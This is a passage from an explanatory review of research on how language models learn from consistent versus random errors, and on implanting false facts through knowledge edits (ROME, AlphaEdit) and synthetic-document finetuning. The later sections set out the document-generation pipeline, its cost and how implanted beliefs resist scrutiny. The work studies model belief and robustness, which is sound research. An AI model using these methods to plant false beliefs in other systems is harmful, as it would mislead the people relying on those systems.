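In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether language models treat random errors, which tend to disagree with one another, differently from errors that share a cause and therefore agree. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. In some corpora the errors are random, and in others they all follow one false rule, so the main difference between the corpora is how well the errors agree with one another.

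### One problem in both versions

A program writes the problems, which cover arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives, and checks the correct solutions with algebra software. Each corpus has 5,000 of them. One problem asks the solver to expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x:

| | Correct | Random error | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 × (2x + 5) = 6x + 15 | 3 × (2x + 5) = 6x + 15 | 3 × (2x + 5) = 6x + 5 |
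| Step 2 | 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 | 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 | 6x + 5 − 4x = 2x + 5 |
| Answer | 2x + 15 | 2x + 11 | 2x + 5 |

The random error is a slip in the second step, and another problem would have a different slip. The false rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which multiplies only the first term in the bracket, and the wrong solutions apply it to every problem of this type. Substituting x = 1 reveals the mistake, because the original expression and 2x + 15 both equal 17, while 2x + 5 equals 7. The basic corpus contains no such check, so it presents two consistent ways to expand a bracket and nothing to show which is correct, which is a simple case of the alternative systems objection.

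The main experiments used models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters (another word for weights), which read text one character at a time.

### The compression argument

Krestnikov's predictions rest on a link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns a text probability P, a suitable code can store that text in about −log₂ P bits. Training that makes the corpus more probable therefore also makes its encoding shorter. The minimum description length principle turns this into a rule for choosing between theories. The best theory T of some data D is the one that minimises

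L(T) + L(D | T)

where L(T) is the number of bits needed to state the theory and L(D | T) the number needed to encode the data with its help.

The rules of algebra take a fixed number of bits to state, however many problems they are used to solve. Random errors follow no rule, so the encoding has to record each one. If every problem has 16 equally likely errors, recording them takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits per problem, or 20,000 bits for 5,000 problems. A single false rule is as short as a true one. The argument therefore predicts that models will prefer correct answers to random errors but show no preference between correct answers and a consistent false rule.

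It also predicts that correct answers will regain their advantage when a corpus contains several false rules and chance decides which one each wrong solution follows. Each rule is short, but the encoding must also record which rule applies to which problem. With n problems and N rules, this takes n × log₂ N bits. For 5,000 problems, that is 5,000 bits with two rules and about 16,600 with ten.

There is a gap in this argument. The principle selects one theory, but a language model has to predict the whole corpus, errors included. Suppose that half the solutions are correct, and that a model gives the correct answer probability q and divides the rest equally among N possible errors. Its average cost per solution is

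−½ log₂ q − ½ log₂[(1 − q) / N] = −½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q) + ½ log₂ N

The number of possible errors affects only the last term, which does not depend on q, so the loss is lowest at q = ½ however many there are. Random errors increase the number of bits needed to encode the corpus, but a perfect predictor can't avoid those extra bits by favouring correct answers. If a real model does favour them, it is probably because the model is imperfect and learns a compact rule more easily than many exceptions. Krestnikov presents the predictions as informal claims about an idealised learner, and the experiments test whether trained networks behave similarly.

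### Why pairwise comparison misleads

Earlier versions of the paper measured preference by pairwise comparison. A model received a problem with two solutions, one correct and one wrong, and the test recorded which it found more probable. The correct solution won this often:

| Parameters | Against random errors | Against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.3% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 74.6% | 44.5% |
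| 26 million | 81.1% | 45.8% |
| 86 million | 85.2% | 51.0% |

A model with no preference at all could produce the same contrast, so this is weaker support for the compression argument than it looks. A model that only reproduces how often each answer occurred in training would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of N possible errors 0.5/N. With ten possible errors, that is 50% against 5% each. The correct answer has the higher probability in every comparison, so the model scores 100%, although it gives the errors together the same probability as the correct answer. With one false rule, both answers have a probability of 0.5, so small irregularities decide each comparison and the model scores around 50%.

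The errors were spread across different wrong answers, so each wrong answer could be much less common than the correct one, even if half of all the answers were wrong. Larger models may have scored higher simply because they had learned these frequencies better.

The repair is to add up the probabilities of all the errors before comparing:

share of the correct answer = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N)]

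For the frequency-matching model this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + N × 0.5/N) = 0.5, whatever N is. A share above 50% means the model gives correct answers more weight relative to the errors than their frequency explains. In the main experiment, Krestnikov measured the share on problems from the training corpus, for which this baseline is exact.

Vote-splitting still matters in practice, because a chatbot that writes its most probable answer tends to write the correct one if the errors are scattered. When Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with a consistent false rule got 35.6%. C. I. Lewis saw the same benefit in independent witnesses, whose mistakes rarely coincide, and a model can get it just by counting answers.

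### The correct answer's share

Against random errors, the correct answer's share was 59.0% at 86 million parameters. Against a consistent false rule, shares ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. The models favoured correct answers over random errors, but by 9 percentage points above an even split rather than the 35 that the pairwise score of 85.2% suggested.

Random errors together received 41.0% of the probability. A consistent false rule received between 51.2 and 56.5%, although wrong solutions were no more common. Consistency therefore raised the probability of a false answer by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

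A model could reach a share of 59% without having concluded that the correct answers are true. By the formula above, a model with q = 0.59 has a loss only about 0.024 bits per solution higher than one with q = 0.5, so training puts little pressure on it to correct the imbalance. Imperfect learning of the errors could also produce the figure. Suppose a model gives the correct answer its full 50%, but puts only 35% on errors of the kind that occur in the corpus and 15% on strings that never occur. The correct answer's share is then 0.5 / 0.85 = 59%. This would fit the idea that random errors are harder to learn, but the model would have no extra confidence in the correct answer.

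The evidence in the corpus supports an even split, because someone who had only the corpus and did not already know algebra would have no reason to prefer either way of expanding brackets. Shares just below 50% therefore do not mean that the consistent false rule fooled the models.

The shares fall short of an even split, and the cause is unresolved. One possible explanation is the length of the solutions. In the example above, the correct solution contains "15" in four places where the false one has "5", so it is four characters longer. An imperfect model loses a little probability on each character. If every additional character has a probability of 0.98, four of them multiply the probability of the correct solution by 0.92, and its share falls from 50% to 48%. Some of the false derivative rules also shorten solutions by dropping terms. But in the earlier pairwise tests, comparing only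 solutions of matching length changed the scores by no more than one point.

One false rule did worse than the compression argument would at first suggest. The models partly rejected a corruption that followed a single rule, and gave the correct answer a share of 55.6%. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that a false system will do as well as the truth. The compression argument can still hold if the false rule takes longer to state. For example, "find the correct answer and then alter it" contains the whole correct method plus an extra step. But this explanation risks being circular, because anyone can claim afterward that a rejected rule must have been harder to compress. To test the claim, an experimenter has to measure or fix each rule's complexity beforehand.

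### Several false rules and a selector that models can learn

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper. Given the frequency-matching baseline, some of the early results establish little. The most striking of these concerned the number of false rules. In the smallest models, the correct solution won 46.6% of comparisons against one false rule, 77.6% against two and 88.3% against ten. A frequency-matching model would show the same jump from one rule to two, because the second rule reduces each false answer's share from 50% to 25% while the correct answer stays at 50%. The jump therefore does not establish the early interpretation, that the second rule made the false system hard to compress because the encoding now had to include a selector.

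An early control has the same weakness, because its random errors still competed with one another. A consistent false rule spoils about three steps of a solution, while the standard random error spoils only one, so Krestnikov made random errors that spoiled as many steps as the false rule did. Correct solutions still won 74.5% of comparisons against these, compared with 47.2% against the false rule. This rules out the number of spoiled steps as the explanation for the difference.

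A better test of the compression argument is to vary how the false rule is chosen for each problem. Suppose one corpus uses two false rules and applies the first whenever the problem's opening number is even. A model that learns this pattern can predict which wrong answer will appear, so the encoding no longer needs a bit per problem to record the choice. In a second corpus, the rule is chosen at random, and that information can't be compressed. Both corpora can have the same number of rules and the same frequency of wrong solutions. Under the compression argument, the correct answer should have an advantage when the choice is random and lose it when the choice follows a learnable pattern.

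The share is again the right measure because it would be 50% under either selector for a frequency-matching model. The pairwise score would fall from 100% to about 50% if the model had learned the selector, since it would then assign 50% probability to a single wrong answer for each problem. In August 2026 Krestnikov ran follow-up experiments that included learnable selectors and models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the largest of which learned only from synthetic mathematics.

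Results from a small invented world fit neither account well. Krestnikov wrote 15 rules about imaginary animals, plants, minerals and potions, such as that a crystal with a temperature above 150 glows brightly. In one corpus, the wrong half of the statements drew on two alternative conclusions for each rule. Each false conclusion was half as common as the correct one, yet the correct one won only 39.8% of comparisons. Even with 16 alternatives, it won just 60.0%. Krestnikov suggests that models can memorise incompatible statements in ordinary language as separate phrases. This may explain why adding alternatives raised the correct conclusion's win rate so little, but not why a less frequent conclusion would beat a more frequent one. Some of the false phrases may have been easier to predict.

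### When the false rule is more common

In another set of corpora, each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution, and Krestnikov varied the proportions. These are the percentages of comparisons that the correct solution won in the smallest models:

| Correct : wrong in the corpus | 50 : 50 | 40 : 60 | 30 : 70 | 20 : 80 | 10 : 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against random errors | 80% | 79% | 75% | 69% | 67% |
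| Against one false rule | 47.2% | 27.8% | 14.7% | 9.6% | not tested |

The models preferred the false rule on 72% of problems when it accounted for 60% of solutions, and on about 90% when it accounted for 80%. Under the compression argument, frequency decides between two equally compact systems. But frequency matching alone would also produce a preference for the false rule. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would prefer the false rule on every problem once that rule had a majority, even if it gave the rule a probability of only 60%. The 72% is a proportion of problems, so it does not mean that the models exaggerated the majority.

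Early versions of the paper cited the random-error row as evidence that compressibility overrides frequency, since correct answers won two thirds of comparisons even when nine solutions in ten were wrong. Vote-splitting can also explain this result, because if a problem has more than nine equally likely errors, each one is rarer than the correct answer even at that ratio.

The results for one false rule matter more for the question of overweighting. All the wrong solutions come from the same rule, so in the witness model they resemble copies of one report, and adding a thousand more provides no new evidence that the rule is right. Yet the models' preference for the rule grew with the number of wrong solutions, as it would if each were a new witness. A movement that keeps restating its doctrine could increase a model's preference for it in the same way, at least if the corpus contains no other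 evidence about who is right.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of hallucination, provides separate evidence that frequency has this effect in pretrained models. The experiment used pairs of people in which one person fits a question and the other does not. The researchers continued a model's training on texts that mentioned a cue more often with one person than with the other, and mirrored the assignment within each pair so that the names themselves could not explain the result. They restarted from the same saved model for each dose of this training. The model leaned more towards the wrong person when the cue had appeared more often with that person.

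### Wikipedia paragraphs with swapped names

To test whether the contrast extends beyond mathematics, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made false versions by swapping names and numbers for others of the same type. In the random version, he replaced each occurrence separately, so a paragraph on French history might mention the Japanese city of Kumamoto. In the consistent version, he used the same swaps throughout the corpus, so that France might become Japan and Paris become Tokyo wherever they appeared.

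Half the training text was original and half was altered. On 2,000 new paragraphs, the models chose the original over a randomly swapped version in 69.6 to 71.5% of comparisons, and over a consistently swapped version in 45.9 to 48.7%. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. With random swaps, the models were most accurate on place names (82.2% for geographical features) and least accurate on numbers (61.0%).

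Vote-splitting probably contributes to the first result, because each true name competes with many different random replacements. The second result is more informative because each name has only one consistent replacement. There, the models showed no preference for the real world over the altered one. However, statements in the altered world can still be true. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan." In this respect, the test favors the false text more than a test with an invented geography would.

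The contrast also appeared in a model trained mostly on educational web pages with 8% contradictory mathematics mixed in. Correct solutions won 76.8% of pairwise comparisons against random errors and 46.7% against a consistent false rule.

### Adding a check to the corpus

A consistent false rule often fails when tested against a fact from outside its own domain. Krestnikov added such a test to the training data by including a check in each solution, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. The check comes out exactly when the solution is correct, but a false solution leaves a discrepancy that varies from problem to problem. With these checks, the smallest models preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons, compared with 44.3% for the same kinds of task without them. The rate was highest for arithmetic problems, at 95.8%, where the check reversed the calculation.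 It was lowest for tangent-line problems, at 34.8%, because the check was only approximate and could hide the mistake.

The checks don't seem to have taught the models which rule was right, because the same models preferred the correct solution in only 43.3% of comparisons on ordinary problems without a check. The higher score on problems with checks seems to come from the checks themselves, since it is easier to predict that a correct solution will leave nothing over than to predict the discrepancy after a false one. The models learned how checks usually come out but didn't carry this over to the rules. The score with checks was also lower in larger models, at 64.2% for about 12 million parameters and 60.6% for 86 million. This decline is tentative because all sizes trained for the same number of steps and there were only two runs at the largest size.

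### How far the results generalise

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments. The closest independent evidence comes from *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024), which trained models on step-by-step arithmetic with deliberate errors. Static noise, meaning local errors added to a finished calculation, did little harm. Dynamic noise, meaning errors made during the calculation and carried into later steps, was much more harmful, and at high levels it destroyed performance completely. Because the later steps are consistent with the earlier mistake, this result fits the idea that consistent errors are harder to filter out. But dynamic noise also changes more of the text, which is the explanation the paper favours.

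Even 3.08 billion parameters is small compared with the models behind current chatbots, and the experiments with ordinary language used much smaller models. The mathematics corpora also leave out most of what could help a model judge a text, such as who wrote it, how carefully they wrote, and whether anything else in the corpus is relevant to it. Other explanations of why models favour correct answers depend on these clues.

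Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that a model groups authors who tend to be right into a truthful persona, and recognises that persona by features such as a formal style. They finetuned Alpaca on correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to other questions of the same kind rose from 39.0% to 74.4%. Finetuning on wrong answers lowered it to 9.8%. The training questions were factually unrelated to the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general than the answers.

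Joshi and colleagues then trained small models on arithmetic labelled by author. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. When the corpus contained one group of authors who were usually right and another who were usually wrong, the models could predict which meaning a new author would use for an operation they had not seen that author use. They could not do this when each author was right about different operations. In one such case, the models predicted that the most reliable new author would be wrong about an operation because the most similar author in the corpus was wrong about it.

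This account can't explain the 59% share in Krestnikov's experiment, where the solutions have no named authors and share one style. But Joshi and colleagues made the true and false meanings equally easy to compute, and left open whether truth might be simpler to model in real text. The two mechanisms could operate together, and for pseudolaw they might have opposite effects. Consistency makes the doctrine easier to learn, but a distinctive vocabulary makes its authors easier to recognise as a group, so a model could learn to predict their essays very well without giving the same answers to everyone else.

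*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that false statements cluster. Among event mentions in a collection of news articles that annotators had labelled as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened, 2.09% were labelled as not having happened. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both have that label about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. A model that detects a false statement in a text can therefore predict the next statement better.

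One demonstration used a very small model and pairs of statements that were either both correct or both filled in at random. If half the pairs are correct, the model can reduce its loss on the second statement by up to one bit by identifying which type of pair it is processing. The model first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true pairs from false ones. But "true" here means the most frequent answer in training, and the false answers are random. If the false pairs all came from one consistent system that was as common as the truth, the model would benefit just as much from telling the two systems apart, but frequency would no longer indicate which one was true.

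Style and corroboration also matter. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) finetuned models on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two sets of facts, each written in a different style. Each set appeared in five texts, so the number of texts could not favor either one. LLaMA-2-7B preferred facts from newspaper-style texts to those from novel-style texts in 63.9% of comparisons, and facts from correctly spelled texts to those from misspelled ones in 59.5%. It still preferred the newspaper-style facts when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel.

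Li and colleagues think that models learn such preferences because formal texts agree more often with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral texts that supported one group's claims more often than the other's. The model then preferred the better-supported group's new claims about other people, even though the neutral texts supported neither side on those claims. When both groups had equal support, the model had no clear preference. The people were fictitious, so the preference came entirely from the newspapers' agreement with other texts that the researchers had written.

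## Implanting a false fact: a single edit against a consistent set of documents

Krestnikov's models had not learned any algebra before they were trained on the false rule. A chatbot has usually already learned something about the subject of a false document, which might protect it from believing the document. For example, most chatbots give about 350°F as the oven temperature for a cake. Researchers have tried to make them believe it is 450°F, either by a knowledge edit, which changes the weights that link cakes to 350°F, or by training on thousands of machine-written documents that all assume 450°F. The edit adds only the claim, while the documents surround it with coherent text, but neither adds any evidence about cakes.

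### How ROME rewrites one association

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms the information at each token separately. To find where a fact is stored, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then scrambled the subject's name with random noise and restored the recorded activations one at a time.

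Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs contributed much more at that position than attention did.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat a middle-layer MLP as a store of keys and values. The first half of the MLP turns the subject into a list of numbers, the key k. The second half multiplies the key by a matrix of weights W, and the result, v = Wk, is a value that carries what the model recalls about the subject. For the cake claim, an edit has three steps:

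1. Find the key. The program runs the model on "cake baking" after 50 short random openings and averages the keys.
2. Find the new value. The program searches for a value v* that makes the model continue with "450°F" when it replaces the MLP's output. A penalty discourages values that change what sort of thing the model takes cake baking to be.
3. Change W so that the old key k* retrieves the new value.

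The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

Multiplying both sides by k* gives v*, as required. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the edit's effect on those keys.

The edit usually still changes some of the layer's other outputs. Suppose a toy layer has keys with two numbers, values with one, and W = (350, 200). The key for cakes is (1, 0), so the layer returns 350. The key for muffins is (0.8, 0.6), so it returns 0.8 × 350 + 0.6 × 200 = 400. Ignoring C, the smallest change to W that moves cakes to 450 adds 100 to its first number. This also moves muffins to 480, because their key resembles the key for cakes.

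Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts to which a model initially assigns low probability. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary finetuning on a single sentence stating the false fact also reached 100%, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

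One edit to GPT-2 XL changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then generated a biography to suit his new profession, writing that he was known for inventing the first vaccine and that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister. However, the edits work in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

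### What AlphaEdit adds

Each edit disturbs other facts a little, and after thousands of edits the damage adds up. The method that *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced restricts each change to directions that leave a chosen set of keys alone. In the toy layer, protecting muffins means that the change to W must give zero when multiplied by (0.8, 0.6). The change (100, −133) does this and still moves cakes to 450:

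| | Key | Before | Plain edit | Edit that protects muffins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | (1, 0) | 350 | 450 | 450 |
| Muffins | (0.8, 0.6) | 400 | 480 | 400 |
| Meringues | (0, 1) | 200 | 200 | 67 |

Meringues, which the edit did not protect, now come out at 67. If the edit had to protect them too, W could not change.

Real keys are much longer, which leaves more room. AlphaEdit collects keys K₀ from a sample of text and computes a matrix P that removes from any change whatever would affect them, so that PK₀ = 0. It then looks for the change Δ that minimises

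‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

The first term measures the error on the new facts, which have keys K₁ and values V₁. The second measures how much the change disturbs facts from earlier edits, which have keys K_p. The third keeps the change small.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original tests in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, making 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's open models. After the edits, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.3% of cases, up from 7.8%, and in 93.4% of cases when the questions were reworded. For similar subjects, though, the share of cases in which the true answer was more probable fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The mathematical guarantee covers the sampled keys, and many related facts evidently lie outside it. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000.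 The method's advantage was uneven across newer model families.

Suresh and Hariharan did not reproduce one result that matters for belief. The original paper reported that after the edits, Llama 3's text about a subject closely resembled reference texts about things with the new property, with a similarity score of 32.4. Suresh and Hariharan measured 3.44, slightly below the 3.55 they found before editing, and could not explain why their score was so far from the original. The scales may differ, since unedited GPT-2 XL scored 31.9 in Meng and colleagues' paper and 2.89 in Suresh and Hariharan's. But when they compared scores before and after editing, they found no sign that AlphaEdit changed what Llama 3 wrote at length, even though it changed which of two answers the model preferred.

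### Ripple effects and what an edit leaves open

When one fact changes, the facts that depend on it should change too. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test these ripple effects. For instance, if a model learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, it should also conclude that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods of the time, including ROME, often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

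Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that model editing was poorly defined. Which other beliefs should change depends on background beliefs and on why the first one changed, and an edit comes with no reason. Someone who hears that cakes bake at 450°F might conclude that ovens run cool, that batters have changed, or that the speaker is wrong. Hase and colleagues listed twelve open problems and found that edited models fell short of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

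More recent work adds that an edit is easy to detect. ROME's change to W is the product of one column and one row of numbers, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this regularity to identify the edited layer. It also shows how to identify which relation the edit changed from the altered weights.

### Finetuning on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning specifies in advance what else would be true if the false claim were true. The version that Slocum and colleagues used begins with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. If the claim is that gravity falls with the cube of distance, for example, the context can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length or something keeps it the same. In the cake world, professional bakers preheat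 their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water.

A language model then does most of the work:

1. It lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
2. It proposes specific documents of each type.
3. It writes them in full, at about 500 tokens each.
4. It criticises and revises each draft. One round of revision strengthened the resulting belief, but a second did not help.

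The researchers finetuned the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost between $16 and $80 per claim to generate, depending on which model wrote them.

The web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim where it is irrelevant. Without them, a model trained on a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS sometimes mentioned the drug when someone asked for career advice. Each synthetic document also began with a fixed marker, which the model received as input but was not trained to produce, so it learned to bring up the subject mainly when the marker was present. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the same problem in the activations of finetuned models, including the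 cake models. The researchers measured how finetuning had shifted a model's activations on unrelated web text. When they amplified that shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a method for baking cakes. Mixing unrelated text into the training data largely removed the effect, though in some cases the model then learned the intended claim less well.

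All 40,000 documents derive from one universe context, so in the witness model they count as copies of a single report. Even that report is not evidence for its claims, because the researchers chose most of them for being false. A language model with this information should not change its beliefs in response to the documents.

### Comparing edits, prompts and documents

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model Meta released in 2024. They sorted the claims by how plausible they were beforehand:

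| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned the April 2025 tariffs within days |

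The cake claim belongs to the egregious class.

For the prompting condition, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For the editing condition, they used AlphaEdit and split the whole universe context into single sentences, each with an old and a new ending. The edited model therefore also received many of the surrounding claims, but as separate associations. More edits per claim did not reliably help.

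This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for short facts. A sentence about the margin of the Kansas vote, for example, has no compact subject. If the researchers left out the context, the model could not connect the separate facts, and if they included it, the key represented the context as well as the subject. The researchers also made a better comparison, which kept the training method fixed. They finetuned models on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context instead of varied documents. Both sets of training texts worked about equally well on direct questions, but the varied documents did much better on tests of whether the model used the claim elsewhere.

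### Whether models use the claim

Three tests measure belief in the claim without asking about it directly. Downstream tasks are practical tasks where the claim matters, such as writing the smart-oven code. Questions about causal implications cover the claim's consequences, such as temperature safety rules in a commercial bakery. Fermi estimates are rough calculations that depend on the claim through several steps. Slocum and colleagues asked for a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last, which in turn depends on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

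Finetuned and prompted models used the false claim in most of their answers to all three, though results were weaker for egregious claims on downstream tasks. Edited models mostly did not use it. For example, one false claim was an invented theory that traders unconsciously prefer prices in Fibonacci ratios. When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance, the finetuned model attributed the programmes' growth to the imaginary brain scans in the universe context and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the theory but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the edited model, which did not mention it. The prompted model's answer shows that a model can include a false claim in its reasoning without the claim changing the result much.

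Equal scores on different tests do not mean the same thing, because the judge discarded ambiguous answers and its instructions varied between tests. On causal implications, an answer that did not mention the false claim usually counted as true. On Fermi estimates, such an answer counted as ambiguous unless it included specific details of the true version.

How far an implanted belief spreads may also depend on what the training text is about. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on liberal or conservative conversations affected its answers less on questions further from the training topics, although it still affected the results of a gender bias test.

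### Whether the claim survives scrutiny

The robustness tests separated finetuning from prompting. The researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false claim. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
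|---|---|---|---|
| Using the claim in related tasks | Usually | Mostly not | Usually |
| Instruction to scrutinise its beliefs | Large fall in belief | Belief did not hold | Slight fall |
| Finding the error in a text | Often rejected the claim | Belief did not hold | Kept all but the least plausible claims |
| Four-turn debate | Often gave way | Belief did not hold | Kept most claims |

Kansas voters defeated the amendment, but in the false version it passed by 52% to 48%. When told to answer from first principles, the prompted and edited models both answered that the amendment had failed, while the finetuned model repeated the false result. When asked to find the error in a text containing the false result, the finetuned model raised a minor objection about a six-week abortion ban and still concluded that the amendment had passed.

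In the debate, Claude argued that such a narrow vote could hardly have had such immediate legal effects. The finetuned model answered with details from the universe context, such as high turnout in rural counties. A coherent body of text probably adds to a bare assertion partly by giving the model details it can use to answer objections. None of these details had any support outside the universe context.

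Claude's objections in that debate were mostly about whether the story was internally consistent, and a story written to be consistent can be expected to survive them. The finetuned models also usually kept their beliefs when the researchers pointed out a conflict with another fact about the world, often saying that the matter needed a nuanced understanding. They gave way much more when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version. However, a search result with the false version moved the original model about as far toward the false belief, so the models were responding to an authoritative text in the prompt, whether or not it was true.

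Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. The researchers implanted six of the claims, including the cake claim, in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse more deeply, or to imagine that it had a whole working day, and in some runs they forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still chose 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. Longer reasoning may have had little effect only because nobody had trained the model to question its assumptions.

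A finetuned model might only be pretending to believe a false claim. To test this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that the claim was true, and put both models in situations where a false answer would do real harm. On subtle claims and events from before the end of the training data, the pretending model abandoned the false claim much more often than the finetuned model did.

The results hold across several model families. Slocum and colleagues tested Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. They also finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations. Those models came to believe the claims too, and the largest believed them most strongly. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025.

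*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, an outside replication, used a false claim about honey spoiling. Training on 10,000 documents for three passes gave results fairly close to earlier ones for egregious claims. But stating the claim in a system prompt did badly on every measure except multiple-choice knowledge, so how well prompting works probably depends on the prompt, the model or the claim.

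### Why implausible claims stay brittle

Egregious claims were harder to implant and easier to dislodge. After finetuning, the gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when it had to criticise a text that stated the law, it could say the law was wrong. When the researchers showed models the full true and false universe contexts side by side, neither finetuning nor prompting kept belief in the egregious claims high.

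Slocum and colleagues measured prior plausibility in two ways to see how far it explains such differences. They first asked the original model to rate each claim from 1 to 10, but these ratings only weakly predicted how well finetuning worked. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option, and took the average log-probability of the false one. This predicted success much better, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. This figure is rough because there were only 24 claims, some chosen to be absurd and others to be believable.

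The least plausible claims, called egregious, also needed more text. For most claims, belief appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but egregious claims continued to benefit from more. One of these was that programmers routinely skip code marked with the comment "ignore below". After training on 40,000 different documents, the model gave answers to open questions that agreed with this claim 80% of the time, compared with 50% when 2,000 documents were repeated to make up the same amount of training. The larger set was no better as evidence, since both sets came from one universe context. The model responded to the variety of the documents, which often indicates independent sources in ordinary text but did not here.

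A model that always gave documents far too much weight could still believe plausible falsehoods and reject absurd ones, so a dependence on prior plausibility does not show that a model weighs documents correctly. Suppose that a set of documents adds 7 to the log-odds of any claim it supports. A claim that starts at 1% then rises to 92%, while one that starts at 0.001% rises only to 1.1%. The second claim remains improbable, but the documents raised the log-odds of both claims by the same amount, when they should not have raised either.

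The model also had little means of checking many of the plausible claims. It had no information about events after its training data ended, and the false versions often looked more likely than what had really happened. Believing a large number of apparently separate reports of such claims is not obviously a mistake. It is harder to defend when the documents are plainly labelled as false, yet Slocum and colleagues found that such warnings protected models mainly against egregious claims.

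### Existing knowledge as a check

The resistance to egregious claims could mean that a model's existing knowledge, which comes from outside the false documents, acts as a check on them. The people who wrote ordinary recipes had no connection with the researchers' pipeline, and many had presumably baked the cakes. Their agreement on about 350°F is therefore evidence for that temperature, except where one recipe copies another.

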